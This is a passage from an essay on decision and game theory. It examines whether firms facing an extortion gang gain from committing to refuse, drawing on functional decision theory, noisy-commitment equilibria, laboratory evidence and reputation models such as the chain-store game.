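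So causal and functional decision theory agree about a company that can commit before the gang assesses it. MacAskill, who rejects functional decision theory, accepts that it can be worthwhile to be the sort of person who resists blackmail if others can tell that one is. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a version of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Wolfgang Schwarz asks why their theory needs to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it cannot have. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain option, which is at least possible. That supposition is enough for a company choosing a policy in advance.

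### Does the advice jump at an arbitrary point?

MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running or representing the chooser's algorithm. Functional decision theory should therefore treat the resulting predictions as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. But the appeal of taking one box helped motivate the theory, and that appeal doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

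This is a fair criticism of how people argue for the theory, but the advice is correct against a gang that bases its predictions on nationality or genes. A predictor that filled the box for everybody would be right about every player who took one box, but players should still take both. In one reply to MacAskill, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on the theory, asks whether the predictor uses features that the player can control. That is a better test than whether the predictor runs the player's algorithm, because it also covers the lawyer who finds the contract.

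MacAskill next objects that no sharp line separates correlation from prediction, so the theory's advice must change abruptly at some arbitrary point. Suppose a physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also, by some mechanism, puts money in that box. The theory recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the mechanism includes another agent, who checks for the condition and fills the box if the condition is present. MacAskill expects the theory to recommend taking one box instead, and asks why involving an agent should matter, or how much that agent would have to understand.

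It shouldn't matter, and the theory doesn't have to imply that it does. As the same staff member replies, the condition comes before the decision in either case, so the player should take both boxes. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) raises a similar problem, in which an algorithm checks whether someone has the lesion and harms their health if they do. The algorithm's output depends on the lesion, and deciding not to smoke changes neither. The gene-reading gang is another such case, and its responsiveness is zero however clever it is.

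MacAskill also describes a series of cases in which the physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point the advice must change from taking both boxes to taking one, but it seems implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

Defenders can accept that the advice changes, perhaps more than once. A player should take both boxes if the predictor looks only at nationality, and usually also if it relies on a vague impression, but should take only one if it runs a good simulation. If the player can tell whether it is inside the simulation, the best plan is to take one box there and both in reality. On this view, the advice changes whenever the player can exploit different links between decision and prediction. Another reply to MacAskill is that any choice between two options can switch suddenly. If the price of one hotel rises a cent at a time, a traveller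 will eventually switch to another.

The hotel comparison works only if the two options are about equally good at the point where the advice switches. They wouldn't be if the prediction depended either entirely on the choice or not at all. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is $1,000 worse than taking both if the prediction is merely correlated with the choice, but $979,000 better if the prediction depends on it. A trivial physical change would then shift the comparison by $980,000.

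Treating dependence as a matter of degree removes this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Functional Decision Theory* that an imperfect model leaves the dependence "weakened, but not eliminated". In Newcomb's problem, the advantage of taking one box is R × $1,000,000 − $1,000. As a process gradually becomes a predictor, R rises from zero, and the advice changes from taking both boxes to taking one when R reaches 0.001. If both kinds of error are equally likely, this is the 50.05% accuracy found earlier. Near that point the two options have almost the same expected value, so choosing the wrong one costs very little.

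The same is true of threats. Suppose the gang detects the company's policy with probability R, and otherwise assumes that the company will yield. A company that yields always loses 10, and one that refuses loses 30(1 − R) on average.

| Responsiveness | Refuser's loss | Yielder's loss | Gang's accuracy if 10% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.33 | 20 | 10 | 93.3% |
| 0.65 | 10.5 | 10 | 96.5% |
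| 0.70 | 9 | 10 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The better policy changes at R = 2/3, where both policies cost 10. A company that slightly misjudges R near that point will lose little by choosing the wrong policy. The gang's overall accuracy is a poor guide to R, since it rises only from 90% to 96.7% as R rises from 0 to 2/3.

A small physical change can still have a large effect on R. If one cable carries the company's current policy to the gang's computer, cutting it lowers R from 1 to 0. This drop isn't arbitrary, because the cable made the reading depend on the policy.

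The gang's own threshold causes another jump. If half of companies refuse, a refuser's average loss drops from 30 to 5 when accuracy reaches 83.3%. If a company knew the gang's payoffs exactly, its best policy would change suddenly, and by a large margin.

The company's uncertainty about the gang makes this change gradual. Suppose the company knows only that the gang loses between 1 and 3 when a threat fails, with every value equally likely. At 80% accuracy, there is then a 25% chance that the gang acts on its readings, and that chance rises steadily as accuracy improves.

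| Accuracy | Chance that the gang acts on its readings | Refuser's loss | Yielder's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 24 | 9.5 |
| 85% | 62% | 14.3 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 94% | 4.5 | 9.1 |

If the company knew that a failed threat cost the gang 2, refusing would be the better policy at 85% accuracy. Because the company is uncertain about this cost, there is still a 38% chance that the gang will ignore its readings and threaten everyone, so refusing is not the better policy.

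### How could anyone measure the dependence?

Treating dependence as a matter of degree is useful only if we can determine the degree. MacAskill doubts that there is even a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. Whether it computes the same function depends on what the minus sign means there, which nothing in the machine determines.

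For a company facing a gang, this doesn't matter much. If the gang's model printed its predictions in French, or used a minus sign for "will refuse", the gang would still understand them. The company only needs to know whether the model's output would change if the company's policy did. If the company adopts its policy before the reading, it could in principle find this out by experiment, as with the random assignment of policies.

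The difficulty returns for a founder who decides after the gang has taken its reading. No experiment can change her decision and then check what the gang predicted earlier. She has to work out what the gang's model would have shown if her reasoning had led to a different decision. Schwarz objects that the theory doesn't explain how to calculate this, and *Functional Decision Theory* itself calls finding such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that the problem has no solution. According to that paper, if someone plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar but not identical twin, there is no principled way to say how closely their algorithms match, apart from how often their choices coincide.

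The founder should yield if R is 0.6 and refuse if it is 0.7, but without such a method she can't tell which it is. The question is easier for a company that commits before the gang looks, because its policy then affects the gang's reading through ordinary cause and effect.

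## Does a small chance of misreading destroy the value of commitment?

A company's commitment can change the gang's reading, but the gang will hold back only if it trusts that reading. How much it should trust the reading depends on what it already expects the company to do, and in an equilibrium those expectations are correct. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that this can make commitment worthless. In his argument, the advantage of committing first disappears if the second player sees the first player's choice with "even a slight amount of noise".

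### Why a contrary signal looks like an error

Bagwell's example involves two firms. The leader either expands its output or holds it steady, and the follower then either gives way or competes. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a laboratory game with the same incentives. Its payoffs in German marks, the leader's first, are:

| | Follower gives way | Follower competes |
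|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader is in the company's position and the follower in the gang's. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, it gives way when the leader expands, because it gets 2.40 instead of 0.80, and competes when the leader holds, because it gets 4.80 instead of 3.20. The leader therefore gets 4.80 by expanding and 3.20 by holding, so it expands. If the follower sees nothing, the leader earns 1.60 more by holding, whatever the follower does. The leader then holds, the follower competes, and the leader gets 3.20.

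Now suppose the follower receives a signal, "expanded" or "held", that is wrong 1% of the time. In an equilibrium where the leader was certain to expand, the follower would know this before receiving the signal. It would therefore treat a "held" signal as an error and give way after either signal. But then the leader could earn 6.40 instead of 4.80 by holding, because the follower would still give way. The leader would switch to holding, so no such equilibrium exists.

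In one equilibrium, the leader is certain to hold. The follower dismisses "expanded" as an error and competes, so a leader that expanded would get 1.60 instead of 3.20. This is the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises, and its outcome is the same as if the follower saw nothing. An error rate of one in a million has the same effect as 1%, because the follower starts with zero odds that the leader expanded, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard games, a small fee for looking can do the same damage as a small error.

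### An equilibrium with occasional lapses

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, the game always has such an equilibrium close to the outcome with full commitment.

In Huck and Müller's game, the leader in this equilibrium expands with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate. With 1% noise, 9,900 of every 10,000 leaders expand and 100 hold. The signal "held" comes up for 99 leaders that expanded and 99 that held, so a follower that sees it should think the two equally likely. With these payoffs, a wrong reply lowers the follower's payoff by 1.60 in either case, so it has no reason to prefer either reply and can randomise.

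The follower always gives way after "expanded". Let y be the probability that it gives way after "held". For the leader to randomise too, expanding and holding must earn the same on average. Holding brings an extra 1.60 whatever the follower does, and the follower's giving way is worth 3.20 to the leader. Expanding must therefore make the follower half as likely again, in absolute terms, to give way: the probability has to rise by 1/2. It is (1 − ε) + εy if the leader expands and ε + (1 − ε)y if it holds, so

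(1 − 2ε)(1 − y) = 1/2,

which gives

y = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

| Error rate | Leader expands | Follower gives way after "held" | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49.0% | 4.78 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.60 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.00 |

Even at the highest of these error rates, the leader does better than the 3.20 it would get without commitment. Above an error rate of 25%, the formula gives a negative probability, so the equilibrium no longer exists. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) computed the equilibria of Bagwell's own example across a range of accuracies and found the same limit. The equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists if the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, or at most one quarter of the time, because the follower can then reverse the signal.

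The factor 1 − 2ε is the signal's responsiveness, which must be at least 1/2 here. At 1/2, a leader does equally well by expanding or holding if the follower always acts on the signal. The company's 75% threshold has the same meaning, although the two figures match only because of the payoffs chosen.

### Which equilibrium should the players expect?

The game also has a third equilibrium, in which the leader expands only with probability ε. The dispute is over which equilibrium players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens drew on work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten to construct a theory of equilibrium selection that selects the mixed equilibrium close to full commitment.

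The equilibrium without commitment has a different advantage because it is strict, meaning that any player who alone changed strategy would do worse. In the mixed equilibrium, each player could change its probabilities without losing anything. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked where large populations of leaders and followers would end up if they adjusted their behaviour over time.

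Their answer depends on how the players adjust. If strategies spread gradually according to how well they do, a population that starts near the equilibrium without commitment settles there. The range of starting points from which this happens does not shrink to nothing as the noise disappears. When few leaders expand, a follower that ignores its signals loses very little, so heeding them spreads slowly. Each leader that expands in vain loses 1.60, so expansion can die out before followers learn to respond to it.

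In finite populations with rare random changes of strategy, the equilibrium without commitment prevails in the long run if the population is larger than 1/ε, where ε is the noise level. With 1% noise, that means more than 100 players.

Only one of the processes clearly favours commitment, the one in which a small fraction of players at each moment switches to the best reply against the exact current mix of strategies. As the noise shrinks, almost every starting point leads to the mixed equilibrium near full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag consider this process somewhat unrealistic, because players who had met only a finite number of opponents could not know the exact mix.

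Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, instead questions what a follower should believe after a very rare signal. Suppose a worker's output matches their effort except once in 10,000 times, when it falls one unit short. If an employer sees output one unit below the effort they expected, the standard theory requires them to keep believing that the worker made the expected effort, but Kim finds it more reasonable to suspect the worker of slacking.

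Kim therefore requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule only after signals that are reasonably likely in equilibrium. After a rarer signal, the follower may conclude that the leader has done something unexpected, which can restore the first-mover advantage. Kim cites experiments in which people departed further from Bayes' rule after rare events. The change would not help a company facing a gang that misreads one yielder in ten, because mistaken readings of "will refuse" would be common enough for Bayes' rule to apply.

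### What players did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller ran their game at Humboldt University in Berlin with error rates of 0%, 1% and 10%. Each treatment had 40 economics students, half as leaders and half as followers, who played five rounds, each with a new anonymous partner. In the two noisy treatments, leaders put their written choice inside an envelope. A draw from 100 numbered chips decided whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. Followers wrote their reply on the sealed envelope and could open it only afterwards.

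Play in the 10% treatment was still changing in the fifth round, so Huck and Müller ran another session at that error rate with 22 new participants and ten rounds. The table shows how many leaders expanded.

| Round | No noise (of 20) | 1% noise (of 20) | 10% noise (of 20) | 10% noise, extra session (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
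| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 6 | | | | 8 |
| 7 | | | | 8 |
| 8 | | | | 9 |
| 9 | | | | 9 |
| 10 | | | | 9 |

Most leaders held in the first round with 10% noise, which gives Bagwell's prediction some support, but they moved towards expanding with experience. By the fifth round with 1% noise, 19 of 20 leaders expanded. That was more than in the treatment with no noise, where Huck and Müller suspect that players had become bored. In the last three rounds of the extra session, every decision to hold came from the same two leaders, who said afterwards that holding seemed less risky.

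Leaders benefited from commitment because followers mostly believed the signals they received. Across the three noisy sessions, followers competed after an "expanded" signal in only 16 of 208 cases, counting from the tables. (The paper's text gives 212, but that is the number of times leaders expanded, not the number of "expanded" signals.) After a "held" signal, followers competed in 88 of 102 cases.

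That second figure fits the mixed equilibrium poorly. In that equilibrium, followers would give way after 49% of "held" signals with 1% noise, but they did so after 4 of 18 (22%). With 10% noise, they would give way after 37.5%, but they did so after 10 of 84 (12%). Huck and Müller tested the equilibrium only on the final rounds, which had too few "held" signals to rule it out.

The followers had good reason to believe a "held" signal, because leaders held much more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. Of the 102 "held" signals, 92 were true. With 10% noise, given how followers replied, a leader could expect an average of about 4.34 marks from expanding and about 3.84 from holding, so leaders who tried both could learn that expanding paid better.

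The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game, while the working paper covers three. Its abstract repeats that experienced players' behavior did not support Bagwell's result, but omits the working paper's claim of some support for the mixed equilibrium. The counts support the published wording more strongly.

### Two equilibria of the noisy threat game

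Noise affects the threat game differently from the market game. Suppose every company yields and the gang threatens every company, whatever its reading. A company that switched to refusing would still lose 20 more, and a gang that spared the companies it read as refusers would give up 10 each time. Either side would lose by changing alone, so this equilibrium is strict at any accuracy below 100%. With perfect readings, the gang would never mistake a yielder for a refuser, so it could plan to spare refusers without losing anything.

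There is also an equilibrium in which every company refuses and the gang threatens nobody. The gang would lose 2 by threatening any company, even one it read as a yielder, because it would treat that reading as an error. A company that secretly became a yielder would neither gain nor lose, since the gang still wouldn't threaten it. In the market game, by contrast, a leader that secretly held would gain 1.60, which is why certain commitment breaks down there.

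Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that at least one outcome of the game without noise nearly always survives small amounts of noise. Their result assumes that payoffs have no special ties, so it doesn't cover the threat game, where a company gets 0 under either policy if there is no threat. Both outcomes of the threat game survive, but the one without threats depends on companies continuing to refuse even though they have no positive reason to.

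Accurate readings can give companies a reason to return to refusing. Suppose a few companies drift into yielding while the gang reads with 90% accuracy. Once yielders make up more than 2.2% of the list, the odds that a company read as a yielder will refuse fall below 5 to 1, and the gang starts threatening such companies. Refusers then lose 3 on average and yielders lose 9, which favors refusing. At 60% accuracy, threats start when yielders exceed 11.8% of the list, but refusers then lose 12 on average and yielders lose 6, so more companies switch to yielding. Once refusers fall below 76.9% of the list, the gang threatens everyone.

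If a commitment costs something to maintain, the threat game behaves like Bagwell's. With legal fees of 0.3 per contract, for example, universal refusal is no longer an equilibrium, because each company is tempted to free-ride on the others' refusal. At 90% accuracy, there is instead a mixed equilibrium in which 97.8% of companies refuse and the gang threatens 5% of those it reads as yielders. A refuser pays 0.3 in fees and loses an average of 0.15 to mistaken threats, while a yielder pays no fees but loses an average of 0.45 to threats, so neither would gain by switching. This equilibrium is the counterpart of van Damme and Hurkens's, and it preserves nearly all of the benefit of commitment.

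### The first company to refuse

Deterrence is harder to establish when everyone starts out paying. Suppose all 1,000 companies on the list are yielders and one of them commits to refusing. At 90% accuracy, the gang was already misreading about 100 yielders as refusers. It will probably read the new refuser correctly, but it can't tell that company apart from the ones it misreads. If the gang knew that the list contained exactly one refuser, it would put the chance that any particular company it read as a refuser would refuse at 0.9%. Its readings would have to be 99.98% accurate before it spared the companies it read as refusers. If it were certain that everyone yielded, it would spare them only if its readings were 100% accurate.

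This problem arises because yielders can look like refusers, not the reverse. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) explain in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that Bagwell's result holds only if any signal can follow any action. In one of their examples, the follower either sees the leader's move clearly or knows that it has seen nothing. The leader then commits for certain if the chance of being seen is at least three quarters.

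A public register of penalty contracts could work in the same way. If no yielder can have an entry, a gang that finds a company's entry knows that the company will refuse, even if the gang has never met a refuser. The gang may still fail to check the register, but if it misses fewer than a third of the entries, the first company to sign a contract loses less than 10 on average and is better off than the yielders. Missed entries do far less damage than forged ones, because even a few forgeries would make the gang doubt a lone refuser again.

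### When the gang knows that some companies will refuse

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that the follower in Bagwell's equilibrium is implausibly sure of what the leader will do. Real followers have some doubt about a leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so they can learn something from a signal. Noisy commitment can benefit the leader only if the signal is useful to the follower.

In the threat game, a reading helps the gang only if it changes which companies the gang threatens. If half the companies refuse, threatening all of them earns an average of 4 per company. With 90% accuracy, threatening only those read as yielders earns 4.4, so the readings are worth 0.4 per company. With 80% accuracy, that policy would earn only 3.8, so the gang does better to ignore its readings and threaten everyone. The gang's uncertainty about which companies will refuse is therefore necessary for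 deterrence but not sufficient.

*The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studied a leader that knows something the follower does not. According to Kim, Maggi found that the first-mover advantage returns if this information influences the leader's choice but doesn't directly affect the follower's payoff. The quality of a company's backups is information of this kind. A company with good backups might lose less from an attack than from paying, and so refuse without any commitment. The gang loses 2 by threatening this company, the same as it would by threatening one bound by contract.

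How many such companies it takes to make the gang heed its readings depends on accuracy. The threshold comes from solving the gang's earlier condition for the refuser share:

ρ ≥ G(1 − q) / (G(1 − q) + Cq).

| Accuracy | Refuser share the gang needs | Loss from refusing, below that share | Loss from refusing, at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55.6% | 30 | 6 |
| 90% | 35.7% | 30 | 3 |
| 95% | 20.8% | 30 | 1.5 |
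| 99% | 4.8% | 30 | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 30 | 0.03 |

Suppose 40% of the companies on the gang's list have good backups and the gang reads companies with 90% accuracy. The gang then spares companies it reads as refusers, so a company without good backups loses 3 on average by refusing and 9 by yielding. All such companies therefore do better to commit to refusing, and once refusers exceed 97.8% of the list, the gang stops making threats. If only 30% had good backups, the gang would threaten everyone and the remaining 70% would do better to pay.

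A known group of refusers can therefore remove the equilibrium in which every other company yields, but only if the group is large enough given how accurately the gang predicts. At 99.9% accuracy, five refusers in every thousand companies are enough. Bagwell's result is the limiting case in which the gang is certain that there are no refusers.

These thresholds also limit what Huck and Müller's experiment can show about threats. With 10% noise, their followers had reason to believe "expanded" if at least 10% of leaders expanded. In the first rounds of the two sessions, 35% and 27% did, so followers had reason to believe the signal from the start. With the gang's payoffs, the required share would have been 35.7%, just above the higher of those figures. The leaders also risked much less by experimenting than the companies would. Expanding against a follower that competed cost leaders 1.60 marks,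 half of what they would have earned by holding, whereas a company that refuses and is attacked loses three times what it would have paid. A population of companies might therefore never produce enough early refusers for the gang to learn to trust its readings, unless the gang deals with the same companies repeatedly and remembers which of them refused.

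## Can a record of past refusals make up for a poor prediction?

A gang that remembers how a company answered earlier threats can combine many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the company is a refuser. The odds of refusal are then 1 to 99 and must reach 5 to 1 before the gang holds back, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 5 × 99 = 495. A single reading must be at least 99.8% accurate to be that strong.

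Several independent observations can together supply the same ratio, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose that after every threat a report circulates about whether the company paid, and that each report has a 75% chance of being right. Each report of a refusal multiplies the odds that the company refuses by 3, and each report of a payment divides them by 3. Reports of refusals must outnumber reports of payments by six, because a lead of five gives only 3⁵ = 243, while a lead of six gives 3⁶ = 729. If the company always refuses, the lead grows on average by one for every two reports, so it takes about 12 reports to reach six. A company that always pays has a 1 in 729 chance of ever reaching that lead through false reports.

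More generally, a report of accuracy q about a refuser adds an average of (2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)) to the logarithm of the odds. The number of reports needed is therefore about

n = ln 495 / ((2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q))).

| Accuracy of each report | Reports needed | Loss from refusing every time | Loss from paying every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 120 | 40 |
| 75% | 12 | 360 | 120 |
| 59% | 95 | 2,850 | 950 |
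| 55% | 310 | 9,300 | 3,100 |

When reports are only slightly more than 50% accurate, halving their margin above 50% roughly quadruples the number needed. Their errors must also be independent. Twelve news stories copied from one informant count as a single report, and so do twelve runs of a model that makes the same mistake each time.

A refusal enters the record only after a threat, so each report requires the company to spend a week offline. That week loses it 30, which is 20 more than paying would. At 75% accuracy, the company loses 240 more than one that yields before the gang leaves it alone, and it recovers this only if it then escapes 24 threats it would otherwise have paid off. At 59%, it has to escape 190. The company could build a less expensive record in smaller disputes, for example by refusing to settle nuisance lawsuits. But this helps only if conduct in a small dispute predicts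 conduct in a large one, and a company might well fight a demand for 1 but pay a demand for 10.

These figures assume that every company either always refuses or always pays. But a company with no binding commitment might refuse a few times to make gangs think it had one, which would make each refusal weaker evidence of a commitment.

### The chain-store game

Economists have studied this kind of imitation in the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978. A chain has branches in several towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If one enters, the chain either fights it with ruinous price cuts or accommodates it by sharing the market. Entering corresponds to making a threat, fighting to refusing, and accommodating to paying.

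Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use the following payoffs, with b between 0 and 1.

| | Competitor | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | a |
| Enters, chain accommodates | b | 0 |
| Enters, chain fights | b − 1 | −1 |

In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to frighten off, so it accommodates and the last competitor enters. Fighting in the second-last town therefore can't change what happens in the last, so the chain accommodates there too. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, so everyone enters. Selten called this a paradox, because it seems that the chain should fight early competitors to frighten off later ones. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that, by this reasoning, the next competitor would expect accommodation even if the chain had fought every competitor so far. In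 *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) asks what the 101st of 1,000 competitors should do after the chain has fought the first hundred, by which point the theory has made a hundred wrong predictions.

Kreps and Wilson solve the problem by supposing that competitors see a small chance that the chain gains from fighting and so always fights. An ordinary chain can then profit by fighting too, because if it accommodates once, competitors learn that it doesn't gain from fighting, and every later one enters.

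In one of their examples, b is 1/2 and competitors start with a 10% belief that the chain is a fighter. A competitor stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 1/2. When many towns remain, an ordinary chain would certainly fight, so nobody enters and the belief stays at 10%. With four towns left, an ordinary chain would fight 7/9 of the time. The overall chance of a fight is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 80%, which still keeps the competitor out. With three towns left, an ordinary chain would fight only 1/3 of the time, so the overall chance falls to 40% and the competitor enters. If the chain does fight, the belief that it is a fighter rises to 0.1/0.4 = 25%.

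Near the end, an ordinary chain has to randomise whether it fights. If ordinary chains always fought, competitors would learn nothing from a fight, and the next one would enter anyway. If ordinary chains never fought, a single fight would prove that a chain was a fighter, so an ordinary chain would gain by fighting.

In general, a competitor with n towns left, including its own, stays out if the belief exceeds bⁿ. If b is 1/2, a belief of 0.1% is enough to keep every competitor out until the last nine towns. The gang's payoffs make b equal to 5/6, so by the same rule a 1% belief would keep gangs away until the last 25.

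That rule requires *a* to be above 1, meaning that keeping out one competitor is worth more than a fight costs. For the company, *a* is 1/2, because escaping one threat saves 10 and refusing one costs an extra 20. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if the company expects it to prevent more than two later threats. Kreps and Wilson report that early competitors still stay out when *a* is below 1, although play near the end is more complicated.

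Milgrom and Roberts get similar results by letting competitors suspect that the chain follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. In their model, a reputation is worth more if the chain will have more chances to use it. They mention that government studies in the early twentieth century found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but add that it is hard to tell whether the aim was to deter others.

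### When the company chooses its commitment

In these models, some chains are fighters from the start, with no explanation of why. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a chain might have bound itself to fight, perhaps through contracts with its managers. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational chain would choose to bind itself this way. In their model, the chain has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan covering every town. Competitors see the plan with a slight chance of error, and any plan can be mistaken for any other, but they see the chain's responses perfectly. In the only equilibrium outcome, every competitor enters and the chain never fights.

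The first half of the proof shows that competitors ignore the signal they see of the chain's plan. In equilibrium they already know which plan a chain able to bind itself would choose, so they treat any other signal as an error, as in Bagwell's argument. The signal also doesn't show which kind of chain they face, because an ordinary chain can announce the same plan without losing anything. The game is therefore the same as one in which competitors can't see the plan.

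The second half shows that the invisible plan can't include a fight. If it did, there would be a last town where the chain is bound to fight.

1. In every later town competitors enter whatever has happened, because nobody will fight them.
2. An ordinary chain would accommodate in this town, since a fight here would deter nobody later.
3. The competitor here must stay out if the chain has followed the plan so far. If it were going to enter anyway, the chain would have done better to choose a plan without this fight.
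4. An ordinary chain therefore follows the plan exactly in all the earlier towns, to keep this competitor out.
5. But then the earlier towns reveal nothing about the chain. The competitor still thinks a binding plan unlikely, expects accommodation and enters, which contradicts step 3.

The proof doesn't apply directly to the company. Step 4 requires deterring one competitor to be worth more than one fight costs, but the company would not spend an extra 20 to avoid a single loss of 10.

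Adolph and Wolfstetter also rule out plans that randomise. They concede that allowing them might bring back an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value, as it does in Bagwell's game. They defend their own equilibrium by arguing that it is strict and that common ways of choosing between equilibria favour strict ones.

A more important assumption is that every chain that fights chooses to. Adolph and Wolfstetter note that if the bound chain had to fight everywhere, their game would be the same as Kreps and Wilson's. So if gangs believe that even 1% of companies would refuse whatever happened, perhaps because their backups are good, a company can build a reputation by acting like one of them. But if gangs believe that companies refuse only when they calculate that it is in their interest, noise in the announcement can leave the company with no committed refuser to imitate.

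### How long can gangs go on doubting?

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) bounds the value of a reputation without working out the equilibrium. In its model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once. If the opponents give positive probability to the long-lived player always taking the action it would most like to commit to, and that player is patient enough, it does almost as well in every equilibrium as if it could commit publicly.

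A gang threatens the company only if it puts the chance of refusal below 5/6. If the company then refuses, Bayes' rule divides the belief that it is a committed refuser by that chance, so the belief grows by a factor of more than 6/5. Starting from 1%, 25 such increases bring the belief to at least 95%, and a 26th is impossible because it would take the belief above 100%. A company that always refuses will therefore face at most 25 threats, however many other companies imitate refusers. At worst it loses 750, the same as paying 75 times.

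Levine and Fudenberg's result needs adjusting when the players move in turn, because some choices then stay hidden. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, give the example of a firm that would work hard for any customer. If customers expect poor work and never buy, they never learn that the firm would have worked hard. The company doesn't have this problem, because its conduct stays hidden only when gangs leave it alone, which is what it wants.

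*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection* assumes that everyone sees what the long-lived player did. The same two economists extended the result to noisy observation in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, later derived explicit bounds from relative entropy, a measure of how badly someone predicts. If a report x has true probability t(x) and the gang gives it probability g(x), the relative entropy is

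d = Σ t(x) ln(t(x)/g(x)),

which is zero only if the gang's probabilities are right.

Mailath and Samuelson set out the proof. The gang assigns probability ρ to the company being a committed refuser. It therefore assigns any sequence of reports at least ρ times the probability that the sequence has when the company always refuses, so its error over the whole sequence can't exceed ln(1/ρ), which is 4.6 when ρ is 1%. This error equals the sum of the expected errors on each report. If every threat involves an error of at least e, the average number of threats is at most 4.6/e.

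If the reports are always right, e is ln(6/5) = 0.182, which gives the 25 threats found above. If they are 75% accurate, a gang that puts the chance of refusal at 5/6 expects a report of refusal with probability 2/3, but the true probability is 3/4. These probabilities are so close that e is only 0.0164, and the limit rises to 280 threats.

| Accuracy of reports | Threats needed if nobody imitates refusers | Upper limit on average threats if companies may imitate them |
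|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 25 |
| 90% | 4 | 77 |
| 75% | 12 | 280 |
| 59% | 95 | 2,500 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the actual number could be much lower. Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Reputation Games*, derive a tighter payoff bound for a player with a given degree of patience, under somewhat stronger assumptions about who sees what. Their bound and the earlier ones converge as patience increases. But an upper limit of 280 gives no useful guarantee to a company that expects a few dozen threats in its lifetime.

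### Why reputations can fade

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, showed that noise also limits how long a reputation lasts. Suppose the company isn't bound to refuse and has refused only to make gangs think it is. After many refusals, gangs are so sure the company is bound that they would dismiss one report of a payment as an error. The company can then pay the next gang, save 20 and lose almost nothing in reputation. It will be tempted to do this again, and over time the payments show up in the reports. Cripps and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the other side almost surely learns that such a player was never committed.

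This doesn't contradict the payoff bounds, which concern a patient player's average payoff calculated at the start. A reputation can be valuable for years and still disappear eventually. If everyone observes the player's actions perfectly, the reputation can last forever, because a single lapse would reveal that the player isn't committed to refusing.

The theorem assumes that informative reports keep arriving whatever the other side does. In the threat game, a gang that stays away learns nothing about whether the company would have paid. A reputation that has stopped every threat therefore doesn't wear out in this way, though it might if some gangs kept threatening anyway. A company bound by a penalty contract is even safer, because it never makes the secret payments that expose an imitator.

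Reputations can also last if the long-lived player is sometimes replaced, as when a company gets new owners. Wolitzky describes a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for a small, constant chance of replacement. At any later date the player has the same payoff guarantee as at the start, except that the initial belief is multiplied by the chance of replacement. If both are 1%, the effective belief is 0.01%, and the limit of 25 threats with a perfect record rises to 50.

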